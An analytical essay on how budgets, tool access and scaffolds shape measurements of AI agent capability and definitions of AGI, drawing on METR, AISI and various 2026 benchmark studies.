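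The curves crossed because the agents' scores rose quickly and then flattened, while the people's kept climbing. METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon picks the apples within its reach, and more time adds little. For the same reason, if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it twice won't double the gain, because the second run will mostly find improvements that the first already found.

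Best-of-k sampling, in which testers run an agent k separate times and keep the best result, has a similar weakness. If the scores of separate runs follow a bell curve, the best of 10 lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in spending raises the best score by less than the one before. The runs also share no information, while a person in the thirtieth hour of a project can use what they learned in the first 29.

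Somebody also has to pick the best result, which is easy when a program can check the answers. Without such a program, common selection methods such as majority voting stop improving beyond several hundred samples, according to a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues that METR quotes.

### The crossover since 2024

The agents tested on RE-Bench are now two years old, and their successors stay ahead of people for longer. METR (2026) measured the crossover again in July, this time in dollars. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress. If s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the agent's and the person's scores after spending x, the horizon is the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x).

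METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight standard chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and used an AI judge to estimate the effort behind each change. It concluded that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026.

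Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, which equals about 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour. GPT-5.5 was second, at $2,300. Their final programs were about 1.5% and 1% faster than the starting point, respectively. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again.

That number is uncertain because it depends on how much a 1% speedup costs people to achieve. If it costs them $1,000, the horizon drops to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' spending, because METR gave them continuous access to 32 chips, which they used wastefully. METR thinks that a thriftier scaffold would not change the horizons dramatically, since the agents had largely run out of good ideas. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes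 as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup.

Agents have gone further on set research tasks. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, which is longer than RE-Bench's longest budget. The speedrun is harder because dozens of people have already searched it for improvements. The crossover therefore seems to have moved to a larger budget but not disappeared, at least for the models of mid-2026. Once agents win at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will have no finite value. METR says that if this held across the field, it would amount to automated AI research by many definitions.

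### How success grows with tokens

Recent tests have varied the token budget while keeping the model the same. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the leading models' 80% time horizon from about two hours to about 14. The higher limit also made progress look faster, steepening the trend for models released over the past year by about 60%. No model could finish a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

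A fixed token limit constrains long tasks most, because they need the most tokens. An agent that fails a 20-hour task may lack the skill or may have run out of tokens. In earlier work on the same kind of tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling adds three points, a 30-point gain takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as many tokens.

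More tokens don't help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with larger budgets than testers normally allow. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
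|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

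The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets are already large. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where even a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and an agent can't check a medical answer this way. Ten separate tries did raise the HealthBench score, but in practice someone would still have to pick the right answer for the patient.

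Splitting the budget across several runs also helped newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though the test used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the exact figures could easily shift. A definition that allows "10 million tokens" should therefore state whether they go to one attempt or several.

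### No written reasoning

At the other extreme, a model can answer immediately, without first writing out its reasoning as models usually do. Each token of reasoning takes another pass through the network. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses what a model can do in a single pass. One pass should be enough to classify a message, send a request to the right department or extract a name from a document. Written reasoning on such tasks uses more computation without improving the answer.

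The paper shows that when each step of a task depends on the result of the last, as in working out who holds a parcel after 50 handovers, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens. Padding the prompt with meaningless filler doesn't help either, because the extra computation still happens within one pass.

Early reasoning models showed the trade-off between accuracy, speed and cost. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the company's GPT-4o scored 9.3%. But o1 was nearly six times as expensive and 30 times slower. The two models also differ in training, so written reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Even so, a definition of AGI that requires instant answers would test a much narrower ability than one that lets the machine write out its reasoning,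 as a person would be allowed to do.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger budget to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running at the same time produced the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking it by computer took another 17 hours.

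How much human time does that equal? The answer depends on the budget.

| Budget | What the run used | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 88 hours | About two working weeks for one person |
| Parallel copies | Up to 880,000 agent-hours | About 440 working years |
| Tokens | About 130 billion output tokens | No settled conversion |
| Money | About $6.5 million at public prices | About 22 working years at $150 an hour |

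The money row builds on programmer Simon Willison's calculation that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share is $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose running costs are unknown, but its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

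Whether the proof shows one system's ability or an organisation's is harder to settle. The agents could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and a definition that uses the word "systems" can include all of that. But OpenAI's staff also made decisions about the run. They started it after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen. When a smaller group of agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. They switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and passed these to the group that found the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working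 under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

Research directors do much the same for human teams, and they don't get credit for every theorem their team proves. The agents clearly did the mathematics. The run doesn't show whether they could also have managed themselves, deciding which problem was promising and which ideas to share. The Euler result is better evidence of that. Nearly 100 agents produced it in about 50 hours, and OpenAI says it came as a surprise. A cleaner test would be to give a group of agents the problem and a sum of money, then leave them alone until the money ran out.

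The comparison group also has to grow with the machine, as in Ngo's (t,n)-AGI. A run with 10,000 agents should be compared with a large team, and it is little evidence of whether a single agent matches a single mathematician.

### The cost of an hour's work

Most work has a smaller budget, and an employer will want to know what it costs to have the machine do a job that a person could do in an hour. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), estimated this from a METR chart of time horizon against cost. He divided the cost of a task at the edge of a model's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon in human hours. If an agent spends $26 on a task that takes a person two hours, its rate is $13 an hour, however quickly it finishes.

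As the budget grows, the hourly rate first falls, because doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon. The rate is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, then rises. He also marks a later saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the limits of their ability. GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350.

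Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising along with time horizons. If so, METR's trend would show what is possible before it is practical, as Formula 1 racing does. He cautioned that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been several times too high.

The method probably also overstates the cost of a typical success. The chart shows the most an agent may spend on each task, and many successes cost far less. Some of the spending also goes on tasks much longer than the horizon, but Ord's formula divides only by the horizon. Failed attempts, however, raise the cost per success. METR's note describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. A $50 attempt that works half the time costs $100 per correct answer, even if spotting the failures is free.

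### Should a human's wage be the limit?

The economic argument for a wage cap is that if AGI means doing people's work, a machine that costs more than the people it would replace has not met the standard for an employer's purposes. A cap also rules out success by brute force. Without one, a weak model with a reliable answer-checker can reach a high score by spending enough on repeated attempts. METR's note quotes the example of AlphaCode, an early programming system that solved almost no problems on its first try but over 30% with a million tries.

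The main argument against a cap is that prices change while the model stays the same. Suppose a machine's work costs $1,500, a person would do the same work for $1,200, and the developer then cuts the machine's price by a third. The machine would become AGI with no change in its abilities. It might also count as AGI in Zurich, where wages are high, but not in Manila. METR cites research showing that the cost of a fixed ability falls dramatically over time, so a cap may only delay when a machine qualifies as AGI.

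A cap makes even less sense for safety testing. A criminal group or a government might pay ten times a programmer's wage for a successful cyberattack, so an institute that caps test spending at that wage could miss the danger. Some achievements also have no wage to serve as a limit. For example, nobody could have hired a mathematician at any hourly rate to solve Navier–Stokes, which had been open for roughly 90 years.

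A wage cap still seems the better default for the claim that a machine matches people across most cognitive work, because most of that work has a going rate, which the people in the comparison are paid. The claim should state the wage, the token price and the date. Testers could make the choice less rigid by publishing a ratio also described in METR's note, the human's cost of reaching a given score divided by the agent's. A wage cap requires a ratio of at least 1, but with the ratio published, an employer could insist on 5 and a safety institute could take a result at 0.1 seriously.

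## Whether tools count

A machine with a $2,400 budget could spend all of it on its own reasoning, or some of it on searching the web, running programs and getting help from other models. A definition that allows "tools" without specifying which ones is too vague, because the word covers everything from a calculator to a fully equipped office.

### Grades of access

The table sorts tool access into five grades. Each normally includes the ones above it.

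| Tools allowed | What they add | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the question and the model's own reasoning | A closed-book exam |
| Calculator or code interpreter | Exact arithmetic, and programs that can check an answer | An exam with a calculator |
| Search | Facts the model never learned or can't recall | An open-book exam |
| Full computer with internet | Ordinary software, lasting files, email and calls | A remote job |
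| Other AI models | Second opinions, specialist help, parallel work | A manager with staff |

Testers can also allow some tools but not others. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, includes results on a part of OSWorld 2.0 that works without the internet. OSWorld 2.0 tests the use of desktop software, so a model taking this part can use a computer but can't search the web.

The bottom row needs the most care. On BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information online, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as part of a group (R&D World, 2026). If the other agents are copies of the same model, the extra points mostly reflect a larger budget. But a weak model with access to a stronger one could pass by forwarding every question to it, so anyone making a claim that allows other models should name them.

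### The parity argument

The usual case for counting tools is that people use them too. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When we judge what people can do, we let them use their usual tools.
2. We should judge machines as we judge people.
3. So a machine's tools count towards what it can do.

The first premise is true of most work but less true of exams. Schools make children do arithmetic by hand partly to find out whether they would notice a wrong answer on a calculator. The argument therefore suits a definition based on economically valuable work, like OpenAI's, better than one based on cognitive ability.

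The second premise depends on tools doing the same job for people and machines. An accountant uses a spreadsheet to do sums, but remembers the clients and learns from last year's mistakes without one. A machine may also need a file to serve as its memory. Tests of job skills rarely check whether people can form memories, because almost every applicant can.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion covers only the kinds of tools people usually have, such as a web browser, and not a database of worked solutions that engineers prepared for the test.

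### Otto's notebook

Philosophers were debating where a thinker ends and a tool begins long before language models existed. In *The extended mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside. One of their examples was the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about a second. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, so by Clark and Chalmers's argument the rotation on the screen is part of their thinking.

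In their best-known example, two people want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled the address, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. He rarely acts without consulting it, finds things in it easily, trusts what he reads there, and wrote each entry because he had accepted it as true.

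Some AI systems now have something similar to Otto's notebook. When Anthropic had its models play Slay the Spire, a long card game, it gave them files in which to keep notes. The files improved Claude Fable 5's play three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. A model that wrote its own notes, can always access them and relies on them comes close to meeting all four of Otto's conditions. Web search does not, because the model didn't write the pages and shouldn't trust them automatically. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail the conditions for most people.

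They also considered the objection that a real ability is one a person can take anywhere. They replied that what matters is whether the tool is reliably available, as a slide rule is for an engineer who always carries one on a belt. For AI, this suggests counting a code interpreter that comes with the product people use, but not one that testers add only for the test.

The notebook argument won't persuade someone who believes that only brains think. They can accept the Tetris comparison and conclude that even an implant that rotated shapes would not be thinking. A test of AGI doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it only has to establish what Otto can do with the notebook, whether or not the notebook is part of his mind.

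### Extending an ability or replacing one

A possible compromise is to count tools that extend an ability and exclude tools that replace a missing one. A calculator extends the ability of an engineer who knows which sums to do and roughly what the answers should be. It replaces a missing ability for someone who has never understood division, who may not notice when an answer is a hundred times too large.

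Otto's notebook is awkward for this compromise because it replaces a missing ability. If it counts as his memory, a replacement can count, at least for the part of the ability it supplies. The notebook gives Otto addresses and appointments, but it helps him much less with recognising a neighbour's face or getting better at a job through practice. So how much of the missing ability a tool supplies seems to matter more than whether the ability was missing.

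### Capability contortions

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, makes the main argument against counting tools. It warns that "capability contortions", in which strengths cover up weaknesses elsewhere, create a "brittle illusion of general capability". One example is using a very long context, the text a model can take in at once, in place of long-term memory. The model seems to remember a project because someone supplies the whole record each time. The paper calls this inefficient and expensive, and predicts that it will fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of context.

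The other example is using search in place of reliable recall. According to the paper, search hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no lasting, updatable memory of its own experiences.

Testers can check the first of these weaknesses separately. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis (2026), measures both what a model knows and whether it makes things up. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score in October. An exam that allowed search could hide these differences between models.

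One reply is that only results matter. A customer who gets the right answer has little reason to care whether it came from the neural network or a web page. People also make up for poor memories with diaries and shopping lists, and few would call that an illusion.

The paper's own remedy seems to weaken the distinction between real and substitute memory. It suggests that a long-term memory might be an adapter, a small set of extra weights that keeps changing as the system gains experience. An adapter may well work better than written notes, but it is also an add-on that developers can store in a separate file.

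A job lasting weeks is a good test of both positions. Suppose a machine has three weeks to move a company's payroll to new software. On the second day, a manager mentions that night staff at one site are entitled to paid breaks, and nobody brings it up again before the first payslips go out. A machine that relies on long context must still have that remark in its context. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding details in texts of up to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so models can now use long contexts much better. But by the UK AI Security Institute's rule of thumb, a week's work takes billions of tokens, at least a thousand times the test's maximum. Much of that is probably the same text read repeatedly, but three weeks of work would still be unlikely to fit.

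Developers have usually dealt with this by having the model summarise its work whenever the context fills up. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details, such as why a fix failed. In the company's coding tool, Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier contexts, including for things it never wrote down. It could find the manager's remark this way if something prompted it to look. A payroll clerk might remember the night staff without a prompt, and by the third week would also have learned which managers tend to forget such things.

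If the payslips are right, and the machine does equally well on many jobs of this length, there is little point insisting that it has no memory. But someone who believes only results matter can't use one-hour tests to show that a machine could do the three-week job. There is little evidence so far from jobs of that length, and METR was pessimistic about projects lasting several weeks in its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.

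### One exam, with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, shows how much tools add on short tasks. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to it, according to the University of Sydney (2026), and the organisers rejected any question that a leading AI model of the time could answer. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8%.

OpenAI's launch page gives only scores with tools for the autumn's models: 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 63.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Those scores are not enough to work out how much the tools contributed. Artificial Analysis lists Opus 5 at 54.9% on its page for the exam, but different testers use different settings, so tools may not explain the whole gap. Pairs of scores for the same model are more useful. The first four rows below come from R&D World's June comparison, and the last two from Wizwand's February list, *Reasoning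 & General on HLE*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5% | 51.8% | 20.3 |
| GLM-5 | 30.5% | 50.4% | 19.9 |

In this group, the models that scored highest without tools gained least from them. This is partly, but not entirely, because they had fewer wrong answers to correct. Kimi K2.5's gain equals about 30% of the questions it missed without tools, while Mythos 5's equals only 13%.

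Tools also hide differences between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 leads Kimi K2.5 by almost ten points without tools and by less than half a point with them. The comparison is rough, because some scores cover the whole exam and others only its text questions. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says people often mix the two kinds of score.

Tools may not account for the whole gain. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with tools, the model could search, open web pages and run code, but it could also summarise its work and continue for up to 3 million tokens, according to the summary page *Humanity’s Last Exam*. The earlier tests of token budgets found that a larger allowance can raise scores on this exam by more than ten points. Search also creates a risk of cheating, since some websites discuss the questions. Anthropic blocked the known ones, had another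 model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had looked it up on such a site.

A gap of five or six points suggests that the strongest models can do most of what this exam requires without tools. Tools may matter more elsewhere, because the exam's questions were chosen so that a quick search can't answer them. On GDP.pdf, a test of 100 real-world PDF tasks, Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% under a strict standard. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports 87.6% with Python tools, though the two figures may not use the same scoring. Exams made of separate questions also don't test whether a machine can remember what happened last week.

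### The Turing-AGI Test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a test closer to the payroll job. A machine and a skilled professional each get a computer with internet access, a browser and software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for them and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the judge might train them as call-centre operators, then give them feedback as they take calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human.

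Like Alan Turing's original test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation, Ng's test lets the judge choose what to ask of the machine. Because the judge doesn't announce the job in advance, developers can't tune their models to it, as they end up doing with any published set of questions. Ng dropped the deception because it rewarded the wrong skills. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's test, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges.

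The training and feedback matter most for the argument about contortions. A machine that can't remember Monday's corrections should do worse on Thursday, whatever tools it has. If it does as well as the person, it has handled several days of accumulated context, though not weeks.

Ng's proposal leaves out several conditions that a test needs. It sets no budget for the machine and doesn't specify how many jobs the machine must do, so one that succeeded only in a call centre could pass. Ng wants to measure generality, which would require many judges and many unrelated jobs.

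### The same tools or different ones

Ng's rule gives the human and the machine the same tools. This suits the question of whether a machine could take over a remote job, since the employer would probably give it the same accounts and software. But the same tools aren't equally useful to both. A screen and mouse suit human eyes and hands, whereas a machine may work faster by sending commands directly to the software. A code interpreter helps the machine but not a call-centre worker who can't program.

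An asymmetric rule gives the machine and the people different tools, ideally the ones each works best with. A safety institute would want the machine to have its best tools, since a criminal wouldn't limit it to a browser and Zoom. But testers can decide the result by choosing the tools, for example by giving the machine search and making the people work from memory. They should therefore publish both lists of tools and explain the differences.

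AI assistants cause problems whether the human is allowed to use them or not. Ng's professional has internet access and so could open a chatbot, possibly the model being tested, which would then have to match a person it was helping. Banning chatbots avoids this, but many professionals now use them every day, so the ban removes one of their usual tools and undermines the first premise of the parity argument.

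Testers could avoid the problem by comparing the machine with two groups of professionals, one with AI assistants and one without. Comparing it with the unassisted group would show whether it matches people's own ability. Comparing it with the assisted group would show whether a person still adds anything to the machine, which an employer would need to know when deciding whether to keep that person.

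## Scaffolds written by people

Two testers can give a model the same tools and budget and still get different scores if they use different scaffolds. Changing the scaffold made almost no difference in some experiments but mattered more than changing the model in others.

### How a scaffold works

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, defines a scaffold by three things it controls: what the model sees, what happens when it asks for an action, and when the attempt ends. In practice, the scaffold runs a loop:

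1. It assembles the text for the model to read, which includes instructions, descriptions of the tools and the history of the task so far.
2. It sends this text to the model and receives a reply.
3. If the reply asks for a tool, it runs the tool and adds the result to the history.
4. It stops if the model has declared the task finished or the budget has run out. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

ReAct, one of the two scaffolds METR uses for most of its time-horizon measurements, is little more than a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. OpenAI's Codex is also a simple loop, but it has a better tool for editing files and much more elaborate instructions.

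The model remembers nothing between calls, so the scaffold resends the history at every step, and eventually the history may no longer fit in the model's context window. When that happens, Anthropic's Claude Code summarises the history and continues, while mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line, stops. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also measured the fixed text that each scaffold sends at every step, and found about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent and 16,600 in Claude Code. Over 100 steps, that adds up to 80,000 tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 1.66 million for Claude Code, excluding any text about the task.

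A scaffold can also provide memory outside the history, usually in files. Codex and Claude Code both have the model keep a to-do list on long tasks, which helps it keep track of the plan as the history grows.

Subagents are extra copies of the model, each with its own instructions and history. Claude Code's main agent can start one to search a large body of code or plan the next steps. The subagent returns only what it found, so the search doesn't fill up the main agent's history.

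Some scaffolds also sample several replies and choose among them. Triframe, METR's other main scaffold, does this before every action. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

Other scaffolds run the whole task several times and take a majority vote. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model tends to give. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is right 60% of the time reaches about 65% with three independent votes, but one that is right 40% of the time drops to about 35%.

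### METR's comparison

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex outperform plain scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks it had already used to measure Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Neither model's time horizon changed significantly, although many people expect Claude Code and Codex to do better because their developers have spent so much effort on them.

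METR used a bootstrap to compare the scaffolds. To imitate repeating the experiment, it drew many random samples from the results, allowing the same result to be drawn more than once, and recalculated both horizons for each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was ahead in about 85%. That favours Triframe, but the usual standard for a significant difference is a win in at least 97.5% of the samples.

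These percentages measure how confident METR can be about which scaffold is better, not how much better it is. The 50.7% result doesn't prove that ReAct and Claude Code are equally good, since chance variation could hide a modest difference.

Claude Code might also have needed more tokens than ReAct. METR had given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens in both, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by that point. METR therefore repeated the Claude Code measurement with 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed.

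The transcripts suggest that the two products were not well suited to the test. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan with a weak solution and submitted it without trying another approach.

A 2026 essay, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the real-world improvement in AI programming during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. This and METR's result could both be correct, because programmers usually check on these products and redirect them, whereas METR's agents work alone. A scaffold can make a model much more useful to a programmer without extending what the model can do without human help.

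### Changing the scaffold or just running it again

An agent can get different results on the same task, so a difference between two scaffolds may be due to chance. Liu and Han controlled for this by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source scaffold OpenCode, then repeating many of the runs unchanged. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects.

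Changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, the same share as running the same scaffold again. Changing the model changed the outcome on 26%. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested in all three scaffolds, passed 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

Liu and Han did find large effects for particular pairs of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on a larger set of tasks, probably because Claude Code asked the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit and OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

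*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three open-weight models, each tested in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

Scaffolds often affect cost more than accuracy. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable improvement in results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) cites a more extreme case. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% on a test of command-line tasks using 3.9 million input tokens in one scaffold, but 52.1% using 256.9 million in another. If a test has a tight budget, a more expensive scaffold can easily lower the score.

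### CORE-Bench

One of the best-known results in favour of scaffolds comes from CORE-Bench, a test in which an agent must reproduce a published paper's findings using its code and data. The test belongs to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models in standard scaffolds and records their accuracy and cost. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in HAL's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. It scored 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini switched it to Claude Code, according to HAL's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

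Carlini also found grading errors. The grader had rejected correct answers on eight tasks, in some cases because of tiny rounding differences, and a ninth task had become impossible because its data was no longer online. Correcting these errors raised the Claude Code score from 78% to 95%. The effect of the scaffold is the earlier rise from 42% to 78%, because regrading might have raised the CORE-Agent score too.

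In 2026 the benchmark's maintainers corrected more errors, removed shortcuts and added ten new tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on the new version. In the table, the developer's scaffold is Claude Code for Claude models and Codex for GPT-5.4.

| Version | Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before regrading | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Just over 41% |
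| Original, before regrading | Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Original, before regrading | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Original, before regrading | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Corrected | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Corrected | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% |
| Corrected | GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% |

On the corrected version, the gap for Opus 4.5 shrank from 36 points to less than 8, or three tasks out of 39. Errors in the original test may have exaggerated the scaffold's effect, although the change of tasks makes this hard to confirm. The gap for GPT-5.4 is the most convincing because both of its runs used the same reasoning setting, whereas the Claude models used extended reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent.

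The table also shows that neither kind of scaffold is always better. Opus 4.6 would look almost twice as good as GPT-5.4 at reproducing papers if both were tested only in CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better when the models ran in their developers' own scaffolds.

### A hundredfold difference in cost

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect across all of HAL. They used results for 18 models on benchmarks including programming, web browsing and scientific work. HAL usually tests each model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark.

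They plotted accuracy against cost for each scaffold, with accuracy p shown as log(p/(1 − p)). This scale gives more weight to gains near 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to the specialised one cut the cost of the same accuracy about 100-fold. They estimate that progress in AI cuts the price of a fixed level of performance roughly tenfold a year, so a 100-fold cut equals about two years of progress.

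The ranking of models often changed too. On GAIA, a test of general research questions, two models chosen at random had a 58% chance of staying in the same order when both moved to the other scaffold, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Rankings on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, stayed mostly the same.

To compare the influence of models and scaffolds, Gundlach and colleagues first predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the cost alone, which explained about 52% of the variation. They then added the identity of either the model or the scaffold. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more.

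The study is presented as a first pass and has clear limits. Every other scaffold is compared with the same general scaffold, so a worse general scaffold would have made all the others look better. The specialised scaffolds may also have been tailored too closely to their benchmarks. Most of them appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether a good result means the scaffold is good or the benchmark happens to suit it.

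### Why the results differ

One reason is the scaffold testers start from. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks. The weakest scaffold didn't compress the history, retry failed tool calls or check the model's work. Switching to the strongest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. Liu and Han compared scaffolds that people already use, all of which work reasonably well. A scaffold can be simple without being weak, since mini-SWE-agent was competitive with Claude Code.

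In the same experiment, changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points, which Zhang and colleagues present as evidence that scaffolds can matter more than models. But they chose the three models for their similar scores on a public leaderboard. If every model in a study is about equally good, the scaffold will account for most of the variation in scores.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used a much wider range of models and reached the opposite conclusion. Bulut treats an agent's ability as a sum:

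ability = model effect + scaffold effect + effect of the particular pair

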